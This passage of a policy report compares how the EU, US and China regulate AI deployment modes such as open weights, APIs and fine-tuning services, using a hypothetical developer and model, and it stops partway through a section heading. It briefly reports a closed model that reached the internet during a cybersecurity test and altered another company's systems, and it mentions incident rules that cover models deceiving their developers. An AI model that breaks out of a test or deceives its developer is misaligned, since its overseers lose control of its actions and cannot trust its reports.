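The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers and dealt with the AI Office directly, so his date is perhaps more reliable. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients,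 but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models.

The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content and hadn't taken part in informal talks. Open-source providers have to publish these summaries too, so a small developer that assumed an open licence exempted it from all the rules could be among the first the AI Office contacts.

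Companies that build on a model can also report its provider through a channel described in the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The travel agency could use this channel if Alder failed to supply the required documentation. If Heron were exempt, Alder wouldn't owe the agency that documentation but would still have to make the usage information public.

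Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta has refused to sign it, according to TechCentral.ie. The company must therefore show compliance another way and, as the European Commission warns in its guidelines, may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

Uuk reports that by late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU. The signatories of the open letter were still calling on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

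## Rules in the United States and China

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Its definitions of deployment modes come from a revoked executive order, a withdrawn export rule, several state laws and bills that Congress hasn't passed. China mainly regulates services offered to the public, a category that fits chatbots more easily than openly released model weights.

### "Widely available model weights"

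Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined *dual-use foundation models* as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as designing biological weapons. Companies developing such a model had to tell the government about its training, its safety tests and how they protected its weights.

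For models whose weights were also "widely available", the order called for an NTIA study of the benefits and risks but added no duties for developers. It didn't define "widely available", but gave weights "publicly posted on the Internet" as an example. With 8 billion parameters, Heron would have fallen outside the category altogether, since NTIA gives models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of what the definition excludes.

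"Widely available" describes where the weights are, regardless of how they got there. LLaMA's weights arguably became widely available through the leak, although Meta had not published them. Published weights, in turn, may not be widely available. GitHub told NTIA that anything posted online is obscure by default, and that whether people find it depends on the platforms that spread it. Alder could therefore publish Heron on an obscure web page without making it widely available in GitHub's sense, at least until someone shared the link.

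NTIA assessed what it called *marginal* risks and benefits, which had to meet three conditions:

- they are greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not
- they are greater than those of other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models
- they come from future releases, over and above models whose weights are already out

Suppose Alder plans to publish a larger version of Heron that is good at writing fraudulent emails. If criminals could get equally good emails from Heron's API, the risk does not meet the first condition. If they could already download an equally capable model, it does not meet the third. NTIA added that publishing an unsafe model isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

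NTIA acknowledged that the third condition also creates a timing problem. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence that would justify restricting a model's weights might emerge only after the weights are public. In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, but not restrict publication yet.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending the reporting duties it had created. NTIA's report had imposed no duties to repeal.

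### The export rule of January 2025

A week before the revocation, the Commerce Department announced an export rule that did give publication a legal effect. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to send most countries the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not control *published* weights, which in US export law broadly means weights made available to the public without restrictions on their further distribution.

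A company could therefore have needed a licence to store its model's weights in a foreign data centre, but not to post the same weights online. Published weights were exempt because an export control can't do much about a file that anyone can download, although the exemption looks backwards if the aim is to keep a capability away from foreign rivals. The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, because a foreign buyer could download the stronger model instead.

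Alder's gated download for approved academics would probably not have counted as published, since most of the public couldn't get it. Selling API access abroad was different because foreign customers would have received outputs, not weights. The rule therefore depended largely on who held the weights, but it stopped applying once they were available to everyone.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

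### What state laws mean by "deploy"

The main state laws base duties on a verb, such as "deploy", rather than on a list of deployment modes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A frontier model is a broadly trained model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

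California's definition covers every deployment mode that gives outsiders access to the model. API customers use the model and combine it with other software through their programs. Customers of a fine-tuning service modify it, and people who download it can use, modify and copy it or combine it with other software. Giving auditors the weights for testing would not count as deployment, even though they would receive more than any API customer does.

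California requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, whether through an API or as a download. A developer's own use of its model is not deployment, because no third party is involved. However, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

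New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "deploy" more broadly than California's law does. A developer deployed a frontier model if it used the model itself or made it "foreseeably available" to third parties, with exceptions for purposes such as training and evaluation. An AI company whose staff used an unreleased model to write product software would therefore have been deploying it. The governor signed the act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law much more closely, so "deploy" probably has the narrower meaning there too.

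In June 2026, when Illinois' SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with California's and New York's laws and found that a draft federal bill incorporated many of the three states' provisions. SB 315 probably covers both downloads and APIs. But a few words can extend the definition to a developer's own staff, as in New York's first version, so a company can't safely rely on California's wording in Illinois.

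### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released that federal draft on 4 June 2026. They said they wanted feedback before introducing a bill, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In July they moved the frontier-safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

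The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (June 2026) defines an AI model as "the set of parameter values or weights that define a particular mathematical function". Under this definition, the weights are the model, so anyone who downloads them has the complete model. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) drops this wording and uses a definition from an earlier statute.

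The table compares how far "deploy" reaches in the two federal texts and two state ones.

| Text | Operative words | Download | API | Fine-tuning service | Developer's own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software" by a third party | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but separate duties apply |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed | Using the model, or making it "foreseeably available" to third parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
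| June 2026 federal draft | "utilization, modification, copying, or combination with other software" by a third party | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but separate duties apply |
| FRONTIER Act | California's words, limited to interstate or foreign commerce | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but separate duties apply |

The June draft excludes access for "development or assessment", while the FRONTIER Act excludes it only if that is its primary purpose. A developer could describe almost any public preview as an assessment, because developers learn from how people use the model. But under the FRONTIER Act's July wording, a preview that mainly served paying customers would be a deployment, however much feedback the developer collected.

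#### When a new mode needs a new report

Both texts would require a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or one with a *substantial modification*. The report would cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, and how far outsiders took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in specified ways such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

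The definition of "substantial modification" covers significant changes in how a model is deployed that require an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are "enabling a new fine-tuning capability", "releasing a model weight" and "adding a new feature".

Suppose Alder offers a very large Heron model through an API in March, adds fine-tuning in June and publishes the weights in September. Alder must produce a report in March because the model is new. It must produce further reports in June and September if those changes call for a new risk assessment, even if the weights haven't changed. Requiring more information at these points is sensible because earlier safety tests may not cover the changes.

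The definition of "substantial modification" is partly circular, since a change counts only if it makes an assessment necessary, and a developer might decide that it doesn't. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria. Those criteria would also have to address further training, because the definition of a frontier model treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as kinds of substantial modification, but the definition of "substantial modification" mentions only changes in how a model is deployed.

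If a developer gives a model to customers under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, the FRONTIER Act would let the developer send the report to the government and delay publishing it until it deploys the model with fewer restrictions. A developer that shared a model capable of hacking with a few security companies could use this exception.

#### Who would have to comply

Both federal texts use California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which many well-known open-weight models may not reach. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives:

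10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

K3 would cross the threshold only if Moonshot had trained it on about 160 trillion tokens, or had spent a great deal of extra computing power on reinforcement learning. Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion parameters at a time, would need about 400 trillion tokens. Neither text specifically exempts open models, but the threshold might in effect exempt efficient models like these.

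The texts divide developers by size. In the June draft, a developer must have more than $50 million in annual revenue to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue minimum for frontier developers. Under the Act, a developer is large if, over three years, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

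Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally. Both texts also provide for outside review. In the June draft, licensed independent organisations would audit developers' compliance and assess their frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual outside audit of every large developer, but continuing assessment by a licensed organisation only for very large ones. It would also require large developers to send the government summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Violations of the transparency rules could bring penalties of up to $1 million each, and each day of a violation would count separately.

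The legal position of someone who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model is unclear. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used for "the original training run" together with any later fine-tuning a developer applies to an existing model. Under a literal reading, a hospital that fine-tuned a published frontier model on a few thousand notes might count as having trained a frontier model, since the total exceeds 10²⁶. It would then have to provide a transparency report if it offered the resulting model to others. This consequence is probably unintended. The EU avoids the problem by considering how much computing power the modifier itself used, and a similar test would help here.

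#### Incidents after publication

Developers would have to report *critical safety incidents*, which in both texts include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and unauthorised modification or removal of them. This category makes sense for a closed model, because nobody outside the developer should have its weights. It is unclear what "unauthorised" means for a published model. If Alder's licence forbids removing Heron's refusals and someone removes them anyway, the modification is unauthorised under the licence, even though the person has not broken into any system.

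The June draft also counts "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Alder would have had 15 days to report each failure it discovered, and such failures might be routine for an open-weight model because people often post versions with the refusals removed. The FRONTIER Act replaces that item with actual harm from a catastrophic risk, adds certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, and shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours.

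The change would benefit open-weight developers, because they would no longer have to report every stripped-down copy they found. The government would lose an early warning, though it could search public websites for such copies itself.

#### Where the federal proposal stands

Congress has enacted neither text. The June draft ran to 269 pages. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan split it up because a single bill might have had to go through eight House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

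Much of the opposition concerns state laws. The June draft would have blocked states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models. According to Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would have become a federal matter. The definitions of "deploy" in those laws would then have mattered much less.

Trahan changed direction on 19 November, when she published an outline that would preserve state laws with stronger protections than the bill's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and bills that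 don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. A company planning a release should therefore follow the state definitions for now.

### "Qualified open models"

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152), sponsored by Republican Representative Gabe Evans, would use openness to decide which models the government promotes. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) gives 27 August 2026 as the date of introduction, and a House subcommittee approved the bill five days later. The full Energy and Commerce Committee would have to consider it next, and the same January deadline applies.

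The bill's central term is "qualified open models", which a press release from Rep. Gabe Evans' office, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), describes as models that US persons develop and make available. The term excludes any model that a "covered nation", or an entity under its control, develops or makes available. The press release doesn't describe which files or licence terms make a model open, so it doesn't settle whether Llama 4 would qualify.

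If a model qualifies, the Commerce Department would look for barriers to its adoption and work with American companies to remove them. It would also assess leading models from foreign adversaries for risks such as data leaks, censorship and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American alternatives. These measures would not stop organizations such as hospitals from downloading Chinese models.

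Open models are harder to classify by nationality than closed ones because anyone can build on them. An American start-up could download Kimi K3, fine-tune it and publish the result, though Moonshot would have done most of the development. If the exclusion depends on who developed the original weights, the start-up's version would not qualify, but if it depends on who released the latest version, Chinese models could qualify after a small modification.

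*GT Voice*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, accused the bill of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. It also cited figures from Vercel, which runs a gateway to many models. Open-weight models handled 54% of the gateway's tokens on 25 August 2026, mainly because of several Chinese models. One gateway's customers are not a representative sample of all users, but the figure helps explain why Congress took an interest.

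### Leaving open-weight models out of government testing

An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 called for a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. White House officials told American AI companies in a closed meeting on 4 August that open-weight models from Chinese rivals would not be subject to testing, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times that cites unnamed people familiar with the matter.

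The scope of the exemption is uncertain. The headline and opening refer to Chinese models, but later passages describe an exemption for open-weight models in general. The administration had not released the framework and might keep it private, so outsiders couldn't check how it defines "open-weight" or whether a gated download counts. The programme is voluntary, so an exemption doesn't release anyone from a legal duty.

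The article gives no official reason for the decision, but it reports arguments from both sides. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and warned that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be obsolete within 48 hours. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that open-weight models benefit AI's long-term development and strengthen its security. An industry letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) compares the choice to the one over open-source software in the 1980s, and notes that such software now supports most of the internet and systems that the US military uses.

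Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. Some officials had considered restricting open-weight models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia chips and improperly extracting data from American models. Those accusations concern how Moonshot built Kimi K3, and a safety test wouldn't show whether they are true.

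A practical argument for the exemption is that the US government can download a published Chinese model and test it without anyone's permission, but needs a closed developer's cooperation to see how a model behaves without its filters. Moonshot would also have little reason to submit a model to the government before release.

That argument fails for tests meant to influence the release. Because publication can't be undone, testing beforehand is most valuable for an open-weight release, at least if an American developer agrees to an early review. The government could have distinguished models that are already public from those that a willing developer has not yet published.

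### Services and published models in China

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone offering a service to the public in mainland China that uses generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content. They don't apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. The Measures' definition of a *provider* includes anyone who offers the service through an API.

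A provider is responsible for the content its service generates. If the provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the problem, for example by retraining the model, and report the content to the authorities. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator.

Z.AI published GLM 5.3, which other companies can host. Uploading the model probably doesn't by itself make Z.AI a provider under the Interim Measures, because uploading doesn't generate any content. Z.AI becomes a provider when it offers the Chinese public a chatbot based on the model. If a cloud company in Shanghai downloads GLM 5.3 and offers the Chinese public a chatbot based on it, the cloud company is the provider of that service. The rules don't cover a Beijing hospital that runs a copy only for its staff,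 or Mistral if it serves only customers in Europe.

This arrangement puts the duties on the company that controls the copy of the model in use. It works less well for a travel agency in Shanghai that builds a public chatbot on another company's API. The agency offers the service but can't retrain the model because it doesn't have the weights, so it can only filter the outputs or rely on the host to fix the model.

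Someone who downloads a model at home, removes its refusals and uses it to generate fraudulent messages isn't offering a service to the public. Other laws punish the fraud, but the duties on providers don't apply to the model that made it easier.

In a technical document published in February 2024, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, told providers that build on someone else's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. A Chinese company could therefore have had Llama's weights on its own servers and still been unable to follow that guidance, because a model can be available for download without its developer having filed it.

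According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 also recommends that developers of open-source models work more closely with open-source communities to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who has which security obligations. These recommendations depend on the people who download a model choosing to cooperate. A list of prohibited uses would also conflict with the Open Source AI Definition, which requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. A developer who put such a list in the licence might have to call the model open-weight instead of open-source.

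### The rules applied to two models

Suppose an American company, Alder, has $2 billion in annual revenue and has spent $3 billion on AI development over three years. It trains two equally capable models, each with 100 billion parameters, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations for each. Both pose the kinds of security risk that the 2023 order covered. Alder offers one model only through an API and publishes the other's weights under a permissive licence.

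| Instrument and status | API model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Alder had to report on training, tests and protection of the weights | The same duties; "widely available" weights were also a subject of NTIA's study |
| January 2025 export rule (withdrawn) | Licence needed to send the weights to most countries, unless a published model was more powerful | No control on the published weights |
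| California's SB 53 (in force) | Transparency report by the time customers get access | Transparency report by the time the weights are public |
| FRONTIER Act (not enacted) | Report at launch, and another if new fine-tuning access calls for a risk assessment | Report at launch; if Alder had offered the model by API first, probably another on publishing the weights |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (not enacted) | No support as an open model | Probably a "qualified open model" |
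| Voluntary federal testing (press reports, August 2026) | Alder may submit the model | Apparently exempt if the exemption covers American models |
| China's Interim Measures (in force) | Alder is the provider if it offers the API to the public in mainland China | Publication alone probably creates no provider duties; a company that hosts the model for the Chinese public has them |

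## Should rules turn on the category or on control?

The January 2025 export rule would have controlled the weights of Alder's API model but not those of its equally capable open-weight model. A legislator could avoid that result by basing duties on control, so that whoever could have prevented a harm is responsible for it. Alternatively, the legislator could consider both the deployment mode and the model's capability, and restrict publication only when tests show that a model is dangerous.

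### What an exemption for open models can achieve

The EU's exemption for open-source models rewards developers whose releases fall into a named category. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows when a rule like this would change what a developer releases.

They treat the decision as a game between two companies. One is a developer like Alder (the "generalist"), which has already built a general-purpose model. The other is a specialist that fine-tunes the model for a particular field. Before they start, a regulator announces two numbers. The *threshold*, θ, is how open a model must be to count as open-source, on a scale from 0 (not released) to 1 (everything public, with no limits on use). The *penalty*, p, is what the developer pays if its model falls short, such as the cost of paperwork that open-source models avoid. The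 companies then act in this order:

1. They bargain over δ, the share of revenue that the developer would get from a fully closed model.
2. The developer chooses how open to make the model (ω), or withdraws it.
3. The specialist decides how far to improve the model, from its starting performance α₀ to a final performance α₁.

Revenue equals final performance, and the payoffs are:

Developer: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

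Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)² ÷ ω − cα₁ω

The developer pays p only if ω is below θ. As it opens the model, it loses direct revenue but gains some reputation, at rate ε. It also spends more on preparing the release and less on running the model, which costs c per unit of performance. The specialist keeps more of the revenue and can improve the model more cheaply, but pays more of the running costs.

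In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, α₀ is 0.1, c is 0.05 and ε is 0.1. Without regulation, the companies agree on a developer's share of 53%, the model stays almost fully closed, and each company earns about 0.048. The regulator then sets a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05. The developer's share rises to 97%, the developer opens the model to exactly 0.6, and the specialist improves its performance to 0.2746. The developer now earns:

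(0.1 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.4) × 0.2746 − 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.2746 × 0.4 ≈ 0.058

If it had kept the model closed under the same agreement, it would have earned only 0.97 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.042. The specialist's payoff rises to 0.109, so both companies do better than they would without the rule.

The first row of the next table is Qiu and colleagues' own result. The other rows are variations on the example, calculated from their payoff formulas assuming the developer's share stays at 97%.

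| Starting performance | Threshold | Penalty | Developer's payoff if closed | Developer's payoff if it meets the threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.058 | Opens |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.062 | 0.058 | Stays closed |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.042 | −0.002 | Stays closed |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.870 | −0.097 | Stays closed |

With a threshold of 0.6, the developer of the weaker model opens it once the penalty passes about 0.035. A smaller penalty costs the developer money without making the model more open, and a larger one has no further effect because the developer no longer pays it. Raising the threshold makes the model more open as long as the developer still complies. If the threshold is too high, the developer closes the model and pays the penalty. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer may withdraw the model.

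The last row helps explain why a modest exemption is unlikely to persuade companies to open their strongest models. A developer earns little from a weak model unless the specialist improves it, but a strong model sells well without those improvements. Qiu and colleagues conclude that regulation can benefit both companies when the model's starting performance is low, but when it is high, regulation can at most transfer some of the developer's gains to the specialist.

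Their general formula for the break-even penalty gives about 0.195 for the first row, far more than the 0.05 that was enough, because it assumes the same final performance whether or not the developer opens the model. The payoff formulas are a better guide here.

The game also reduces openness to one number, although a gated download and a fine-tuning API can each be more open than the other in different ways. It has one developer, one specialist and no competitors, and the cost of improving a model follows a quadratic curve. Qiu and colleagues assume that openness and performance are generally good, so the game leaves out misuse. They acknowledge that competition or a wish to meet a published standard might also lead companies to comply when the penalty is small. The numbers aren't estimates for real companies, so the game can show the direction of an effect but not how large the effect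 of the EU's exemption is.

A full-openness requirement could also affect prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents an economic model in which a developer charges a licence fee to a company that builds on its AI model. If the developer must be fully open, it can't keep that customer in the next period, which changes the fee it wants to charge now. The requirement lowers total welfare if the early loss is larger than the later gain, a result the paper calls an "openness trap".

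### When developers choose their own label

The regulator in Qiu and colleagues' game knows how open each model is, but real regulators and customers often start with the developer's own description, which may be wrong. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) uses the term *open-washing* for developers' practice of marketing models as "open source" despite restrictive licences.

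Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, used 14 dimensions, including training data and documentation, to assess systems that claimed to be open. According to DataEthics.eu, they covered 45 text and image generators. They documented several ways companies were already open-washing. The European Open Source AI Index describes an extreme case, the AI assistant Lumo. Its provider, Proton, calls it open source, but the index found that nothing about it was open.

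Even a model labelled with a permissive licence may lack the documents that the licence requires. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, 2026) audited 6,664 models with links to datasets and applications. The required licence text was missing for 95.8% of the models, and only 3.2% had both that text and the required copyright information. Only 5.75% of applications preserved compliant notices from the models they used. Many of these omissions could be carelessness, and a missing file doesn't mean the developer intends to sue anyone. But a company that builds a product on a model labelled "MIT" can't be sure of its rights from the label alone.

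*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running language models on one's own hardware, and found that its users judged openness mainly by what they could do with a model, especially its weights, and less by its label. These users are enthusiasts who know how to check this, so the finding is weak evidence of how a hospital's purchasing department would judge openness. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) describes a shift in language from "open source" to "open weight", which may make some claims more accurate. It also describes the meaning of open source in AI as unresolved.

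Liesenfeld and Dingemanse object to having a single definition. In a passage quoted in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, they warn that a licence and its definition form "a single pressure point" for corporate lobbying. They prefer a graded measure that combines several kinds of evidence. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, publishes such a score, and no model it assessed for the launch got full marks. A score shows partial openness, but an exemption still needs a cut-off. Developers could then collect points for whatever is easiest to publish and lobby over how many points each component is worth.

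A regulator can prevent much of this by checking files and licence terms instead of accepting labels. If the rule requires public weights, the regulator can rule out Lumo by checking whether its weights can be downloaded. The European Commission's list of disqualifying licence terms allows a similar check, although someone still has to read each licence.

Even with better checks, rules based on categories have a more serious problem, because a category doesn't indicate what a model can do. Tech Policy Press gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. Exempting that version from the government's risk review because its weights would be public makes little sense, since publishing them doesn't remove the behaviour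 and makes it harder to correct.

A defender of categories can reply that categories still work for duties that depend on what a developer has published, such as the paperwork that the EU waives for open-source models. But this argument doesn't justify an exemption from safety testing.

### Ball's test of material control

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft federal statute under which courts would consider both the deployment mode and control. Dean Ball, who drafted it after working on AI policy in the Trump administration, explains in *Be It Enacted*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that he wants to rely for now on the *common law*, the rules judges develop case by case, to compensate people harmed by AI. His draft would add transparency duties for some large developers and block certain state laws for three years.

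The draft lists four *distribution modes*:

- open-weights release, which makes the parameters available for download
- open-source release, which adds the code and training data under a recognised open-source licence
- hosted inference, through an API or a user interface
- on-device distribution

Fine-tuning services are missing from the list. Because the word "including" introduces the list, a court could recognise another mode, but it could also treat a fine-tuning service as ordinary hosted inference.

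The draft defines *material control* as having both the "substantial technical and operational ability" and the legal authority to direct, manage or modify an AI system in the specific context that caused the harm. Under section 4, courts "should consider" the distribution mode and whether anyone exercised material control. Neither factor creates a presumption for or against liability, and the section doesn't create a new right to sue.

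Suppose a hospital fine-tunes Heron to summarise patient notes. Its version leaves a drug allergy out of a summary, a doctor prescribes the drug, and the patient sues. The table applies Ball's definitions to a version on Alder's servers and to one the hospital made from downloaded weights.

| Question | Version hosted by Alder | Version made from downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Which distribution mode? | Hosted inference, unless the court recognises fine-tuning services separately | Open-weights release from Alder to the hospital; arguably hosted inference from the hospital to its doctors |
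| Does Alder have the technical ability? | Yes, it can filter outputs or stop serving the model | No |
| Does Alder have the legal authority? | Depends on the contract | Perhaps some under the licence, but not enough without the technical ability |
| Does the hospital have material control? | Probably, through its training data, instructions and decisions about use | Yes |
| Who is the developer of the adapted model? | The hospital, and possibly Alder | The hospital |

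For the hosted version, the distribution mode is of little use to the court. "Hosted inference" covers both this model and an ordinary chatbot that nobody has fine-tuned, so the court couldn't tell from the term that the hospital changed the weights. The definition of a developer is more useful. It covers whoever sets the fine-tuning objectives and performs or directs the training, and the hospital did both by choosing the examples and ordering the job. Alder ran the training, so a lawyer could argue that Alder "fine-tuned" the model as well. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that control of the weights may decide who counts as the modifier, which would support treating Alder as the modifier.

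If the rule depends on material control, the court can look at what each organisation could have done. Alder could have tested the adapted model and refused to serve it, but a general safety check might not reveal that a summary had left out an allergy. The hospital knew what a good summary needed and could have required doctors to compare each summary with the notes. Both might therefore have had material control over different parts of the system.

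The wording leaves at least one difficult question, because the definition refers to *possessing* ability and authority, while section 4 refers to whether someone *exercised* material control. If Alder could have blocked the adapted model but did nothing, it possessed control but arguably didn't exercise it. If a court required some positive act, hosts would have a reason not to look for problems.

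If the contract forbids Alder from changing or suspending the hospital's version without permission, Alder may lack the legal authority that the definition requires, even though its engineers could switch off the model in seconds. A large host could put such terms in every contract and then argue that only its customers had material control.

The test gives a clearer answer for the downloaded version, because Alder can't alter a copy on the hospital's machines. It also gives a sensible answer for the bank's locked server with a permanent key, where Alder has custody but no continuing control. But the answer in the hospital's case could mislead a court if Heron already had the fault before the hospital downloaded it. Alder controlled the training and testing that could have prevented the fault, even though the hospital controlled how it used the model.

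The main difficulty with rules based on control is that Alder can reduce its control by publishing Heron's weights, and the public can't recover that control afterwards. If liability depended only on control when the harm occurred, Alder could escape responsibility by making the model harder to correct.

Ball's draft has a partial answer, because it doesn't make material control decisive and its definition of a developer includes whoever decides "whether, when, and how" to release the weights. A court could still find Alder negligent for publishing a model with a fault that Alder should have detected. It would be clearer to ask separately what Alder could have done before release and what each party could have done afterwards. Alder always has control before the first release, so publishing the model can't remove its responsibility for what it did or failed to do in that period.

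A model bill described by the Future of Life Institute (2026) puts much less weight on control after release. It would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else alters it "substantially and unforeseeably". If Alder were a frontier developer, it would remain the manufacturer of the hospital's version, because fine-tuning a published model is easy to foresee. The same would often be true if someone removed Heron's refusals. The bill would also void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to others, which would close the gap in Ball's test. However, an open-weight developer could then be liable for changes it couldn't prevent, and might decide not to publish its model at all.

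Lawmakers should therefore distinguish between a duty on those who have control of a model and a duty to keep control. Requiring whoever can withdraw a dangerous model to do so applies to hosts and leaves publication legal, whereas requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its model implicitly bans open-weight release. Nobel and colleagues objected to California's vetoed bill on this ground.

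### Release that depends on risk

A rule can also allow publication of most models and set conditions for the most dangerous ones. NTIA recommended a version of this in 2024, in which the government would monitor models and compare the evidence with specified thresholds before deciding whether to act.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, propose a tiered approach in *Beyond the Binary*. A developer could release a model more openly if it can show that doing so is safe. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could let only verified researchers download it, much as UK Biobank vets researchers who want its medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some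 future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. One possible tool is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated safety standard. Developers would also invest in safeguards that survive fine-tuning, although Özcan and colleagues call existing techniques early-stage.

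Each company currently sets its own standard. Özcan and colleagues contrast Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which the company said might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, with DeepSeek's updated R1. R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025, yet anyone could download it. The contrast shows why a common test would help, though it doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks are a weak substitute for tests of weapons knowledge.

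The proposal sets no numerical thresholds, and experts may disagree about where to put them. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological misuse, one from the US National Academies and one from the RAND Corporation. Both found that AI couldn't yet automate the creation of a biological threat, but RAND was more concerned about how quickly language models were improving. An evaluator would have to make a decision about a particular release despite that disagreement.

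Verified downloads are the weakest tier, as LLaMA's leak showed. Stricter security could lower the risk, but the sandbox is safer for a model whose leak would be disastrous, because the host keeps the weights.

#### The safe harbor trade

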